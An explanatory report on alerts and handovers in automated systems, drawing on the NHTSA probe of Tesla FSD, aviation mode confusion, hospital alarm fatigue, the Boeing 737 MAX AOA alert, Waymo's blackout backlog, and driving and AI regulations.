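Tesla says the driver must watch the road at all times. Its manual page, *Full Self-Driving (Supervised) Limitations*, tells drivers that the system does not make the car autonomous and that they must be ready to act immediately. It also warns that rain, snow, direct sun and fog can significantly degrade performance. Fortune's *Fog dust and sun glare are causing Tesla crashes* (2024) notes that Tesla has repeatedly said the same in public. On this view, the alert is an extra safeguard, because a driver who is watching the road can already see the fog.

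The circumstances of the nine crashes suggest to NHTSA that drivers may not have known that conditions had impaired FSD, or that they were responsible for intervening. Some public statements also conflict with the manual. In its letter, NHTSA lists a Tesla post claiming that FSD "can drive in whiteout conditions" and a post by Tesla's chief executive, Elon Musk, claiming that it "can operate in all conditions". The agency asked Tesla whether each statement is accurate and whether it implies more capability than the system has.

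An attentive driver can see that the sun is low but not how much the glare has degraded the camera's view. If FSD has driven through ten patches of glare without trouble, the driver has little reason to expect trouble in the eleventh. The driver therefore depends on the system to detect when its view has become worse, and the alleged defect is that it often fails to detect this.

The car also has to check that the driver is paying attention. Tesla mainly uses a cabin camera that tracks the driver's face and eyes. According to Digital Trends (2026), the owner's manual warns that this monitoring will not activate in poor light or when sunglasses hide the eyes. Low sun can therefore impair the forward cameras and also lead the driver to put on sunglasses, which disables the cabin camera's check. This would be a common-cause failure, though nothing published so far shows it contributed to any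 of the nine crashes.

NHTSA has not found a defect. The agency must complete an engineering analysis before it can seek a recall, according to KSL's *US agency upgrades probe into 3.2 million Tesla vehicles over self-driving crashes*. If NHTSA finds a safety defect and Tesla doesn't issue a recall, a panel would consider whether to force one, according to E&E News' *NHTSA expands probe of Tesla's 'full self-driving' mode*.

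Tesla had until 12 August 2026 to answer the July letter. NHTSA's *Memo Granting IR Response Extension Request for EA26002-01* (2026) extended the deadline to 23 September for eight of the 24 requests, including those on driver alert design and reducing false alarms. The request for the four time intervals kept its August deadline. The public may not see all the answers. NHTSA's *Notice of Confidential Response to Follow Up Email of 7/1/2025* (2025) records that Tesla sought confidential treatment for an entire earlier response, so no public version of it exists. In October 2026, Digital Trends still described the case as an engineering analysis.

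### Not knowing which mode is active

Drivers who don't realise that they are responsible for braking have *mode confusion*, a mistaken belief about what an automated system is currently doing. In a well-known aviation example, an Airbus A320 descended into a mountain near Strasbourg in January 1992, and 87 people died. The crew used the same knob to set the descent as either an angle or a vertical speed. French investigators considered it likely that the crew meant to set an angle of 3.3 degrees while the system was in its vertical-speed mode, where "33" on the display stood for 3,300 feet a minute, about four times as fast as the intended descent. The display showed the active mode, but apparently neither pilot noticed the mismatch in time.

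In *Pilots' Monitoring Strategies and Performance on Automated Flight Decks*, Sarter, Mumaw and Wickens (2007) tracked the eyes of 20 Boeing 747-400 pilots during a simulated flight of about an hour to measure how well they monitored the displays showing the automation's mode. The pilots looked at basic values such as speed and altitude far more than at the mode labels. They often didn't check that a mode they had selected had actually engaged, and they often missed changes the automation made by itself. In some cases they looked at a label without working out what it meant for the flight.

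These were trained professionals in an aircraft they knew well. A driver has less training and much less time to react. The driver can therefore miss a change in a small text label and be wrong about the mode, even though the label is accurate. A sound, a vibration or a noticeable change in speed is harder to miss. But people may stop paying attention to a sound if every minor change of mode triggers it.

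### Alarms that people stop answering

*Alarm fatigue* is the tendency to respond more slowly, or not at all, after many alarms that needed no action. Hospitals have measured it more thoroughly than most industries. *Insights into the Problem of Alarm Fatigue with Physiologic Monitor Devices* (Drew, Harris and colleagues, 2014) covers every alarm from the bedside monitors of 461 intensive-care patients over 31 days. The monitors produced more than 2.5 million alarms, of which 381,560 were audible, or 187 per bed per day. A nurse looking after two beds would hear one about every four minutes. The researchers checked 12,671 of the alarms that signaled abnormal heart rhythms and judged 89% of them false.

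Bonafide and colleagues (2015) filmed nurses at a children's hospital for 210 hours to test whether they respond more slowly after alarms that need no action, in *Association Between Exposure to Nonactionable Physiologic Monitor Alarms and Response Time in a Children's Hospital*. In intensive care, 87% of the alarms about a patient's condition needed no action, and on an ordinary ward 99% needed none. The more of these nonactionable alarms a nurse had received in the previous two hours, the longer the nurse took to respond to the next alarm.

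The nurses may also have been slower because they were busier, since a restless or very ill child sets off more alarms and needs more care. Slow responses can also be reasonable, because when 99 alarms in 100 need no action, a nurse is usually right to finish giving one child a drug before checking on another.

The false-alarm rate therefore affects a driver's response time. If fewer false alarms cut the average response from 2.7 to 2.2 seconds, a car moving at 30 metres a second would travel 15 metres less before the driver responded. Removing the half-second between recognition and alert in the earlier table would save the same distance. Removing a chime may make a system less annoying, but it doesn't make the remaining alerts more accurate.

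### An alert that could not appear

Pilots of the Boeing 737 MAX had the opposite problem with one of their alerts. Two vanes on the aircraft's nose measure the *angle of attack*, the angle between the wing and the oncoming air. An alert labelled "AOA Disagree" should appear when the two readings differ by more than 10 degrees for more than 10 seconds. Boeing had specified the alert as standard on every aircraft.

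In 2017, within months of the first deliveries, Boeing's engineers discovered that the alert worked only if the airline had bought an optional angle-of-attack display. The display software had linked the two features by mistake. According to the US House transportation committee's final report on the aircraft (2020), the alert did not work on about 80% of the fleet. Boeing decided to correct the software in a later update, kept delivering aircraft, and did not tell the airlines until after the first fatal crash.

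That crash was Lion Air Flight 610, which killed 189 people on 29 October 2018. The left vane read about 21 degrees too high, which should have triggered the alert. A flight-control function called MCAS relied on that vane alone and repeatedly pushed the nose down. Indonesia's accident investigators listed the missing alert among the contributing factors. The vane had the same fault on the previous day's flight. If the alert had appeared then, that crew could have recorded it for the maintenance staff, who might have found that the vane was badly calibrated.

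Boeing stated in May 2019 that its 2017 review had found no adverse effect on safety, because pilots didn't need the alert to fly the aircraft safely. But the alert also served the mechanics on the ground, who had more time to act than the pilots did. The alert would not have stopped MCAS, and nobody can say whether the crew of Flight 610 would have acted differently with it.

For an airline without the optional display, the alert had a coverage of zero. The pilots' manuals described the alert, so its absence seemed to mean that the vanes agreed. A ground test that fed two different angles into the system and checked the display for the alert would have found the fault on any affected aircraft. A simple test of the cockpit lights would have missed it, because the lights worked but the software never sent them the signal. Marking the alert as "unavailable" on the display would also have helped,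 as the live zero does on a plant sensor.

### Many requests at once

One operator can often supervise several automated vehicles because each rarely needs help, but this works only if they don't all need help at once. On 20 December 2025, a power failure put out traffic lights across a large part of San Francisco, where Waymo runs driverless taxis.

Three days later, Waymo described what happened in *Autonomously Navigating the Real World* (2025). Its vehicles treat a dark traffic light as a four-way stop, but sometimes ask staff to confirm this choice. They crossed more than 7,000 dark junctions on the day of the outage, and a spike in confirmation requests created a backlog. Some vehicles waited in the road for an answer and added to the congestion. Waymo eventually suspended the service and had its vehicles pull over and park.

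Such a backlog can grow quickly. In an invented example, 20 members of staff each need 30 seconds per request, so together they can answer 40 a minute. On a normal day, 10 requests arrive each minute and vehicles rarely wait. If a blackout raises this to 100 a minute, the queue grows by 60 a minute and reaches 900 requests after 15 minutes. A vehicle that joins it then waits more than 22 minutes for an answer. Waymo's account does not include figures for its actual delays.

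Each request may have been sensible by itself, since the vehicles were reporting their uncertainty, as a monitor should make them do. But the uncertainty had a shared cause, so adding vehicles increased the number of requests but not the number of people available to answer them.

Waymo said it introduced the confirmations out of caution when its fleet was smaller, and they had worked in smaller outages. It decided to give its vehicles information about power failures so that they could cross dark junctions more decisively. This should shorten the queue, but it also removes some human checks during an unusual event. The 7,000 crossings give some support for the change, but some had human confirmation, so the total doesn't show how well the vehicles would have done without it.

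Hiring enough staff for the worst day would be expensive. A company can instead group identical requests so that one person confirms "the lights are out in this district" for a hundred vehicles, but a mistake by that person affects all of them.

### What the rules require

UN Regulation 157 specifies the timing of the handover to the driver in seconds. It covers systems that keep a car in its lane on motorways and let the driver stop watching the road, but not systems such as FSD that require constant supervision. Many countries in Europe and Asia apply it, but the United States doesn't.

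Under this regulation, a system that reaches its limits must issue a *transition demand*, a request for the driver to take over. The demand must include a visual signal together with a sound or a vibration. If the driver doesn't respond, the system must escalate the demand within four seconds. The escalated demand must include a vibration unless the car is standing still. If the driver still hasn't taken over, the system performs a *minimal-risk manoeuvre*, which usually means slowing to a stop with the hazard lights on. The system must wait at least ten seconds after the demand before starting this manoeuvre, unless the car or the system has a severe failure.

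The original version limited such systems to 60 kilometres an hour, but later amendments allow up to 130. At 30 metres a second (108 kilometres an hour), the car travels 300 metres during the ten seconds. If it then brakes at 4 metres per second squared, which should normally be the maximum, it needs another 112.5 metres to stop, for a total of 412.5 metres. Ten seconds is more than enough for the average driver in the takeover studies, but the slowest drivers need longer, and the automatic stop is there to protect them.

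The rule works only if the system can still drive during those ten seconds. If thick fog cuts the sensors' range to 100 metres, the car would travel three times that distance while waiting for the driver to respond. The regulation therefore also requires manufacturers to have a strategy, such as reducing speed or refusing to switch on, for conditions that shorten the sensors' range. Slowing down is the most useful of these measures, because at 10 metres a second the car covers only 100 metres in ten seconds.

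In January 2026, the UN working party on automated vehicles adopted a broader draft regulation, covering automated driving systems in general, for a vote in June by the forum that oversees the working party. The draft requires manufacturers to justify the safety of their own design in a documented safety case, and to monitor and report on its performance on the road. This suits driverless vehicles, which have no one to take over within ten seconds, but it relies more on the manufacturer's argument and on the authority that checks it. China published a mandatory standard for highly automated cars on 30 July 2026, with requirements for responding to hazards and interacting with the driver. According to Digital Trends, it takes effect on 1 July 2027.

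The European Union's AI Act covers many other uses of AI, and leaves cars and aircraft largely to their own approval rules. Three of its articles on high-risk systems apply to status reports:

- Article 13 requires instructions that state the accuracy for which the provider tested the system, and any known circumstances that may reduce it.
- Article 14 requires a design that lets people oversee the system, notice anomalies and unexpected behaviour, and stop it safely. They must also be able to stay aware of their own tendency to rely on it too much.
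- Article 15 requires the system to cope as far as possible with errors and faults, for example through backups or a fail-safe plan.

These duties were to apply from August 2026 to uses the Act lists, such as recruitment and credit scoring, and from August 2027 to AI built into regulated products. An amending law postponed the two dates to 2 December 2027 and 2 August 2028 respectively, as the National Law Review reported in *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (2026).

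Like EASA's guidance for aviation, the Act sets no limit in seconds. That is understandable for a law that covers both recruitment software and safety equipment, but a provider could then meet the wording of Article 14 with a stop button that nobody can reach in time. To show that oversight works in practice, the provider would have to measure how long people take to notice a fault and act on it, and compare that with how quickly the fault does harm.
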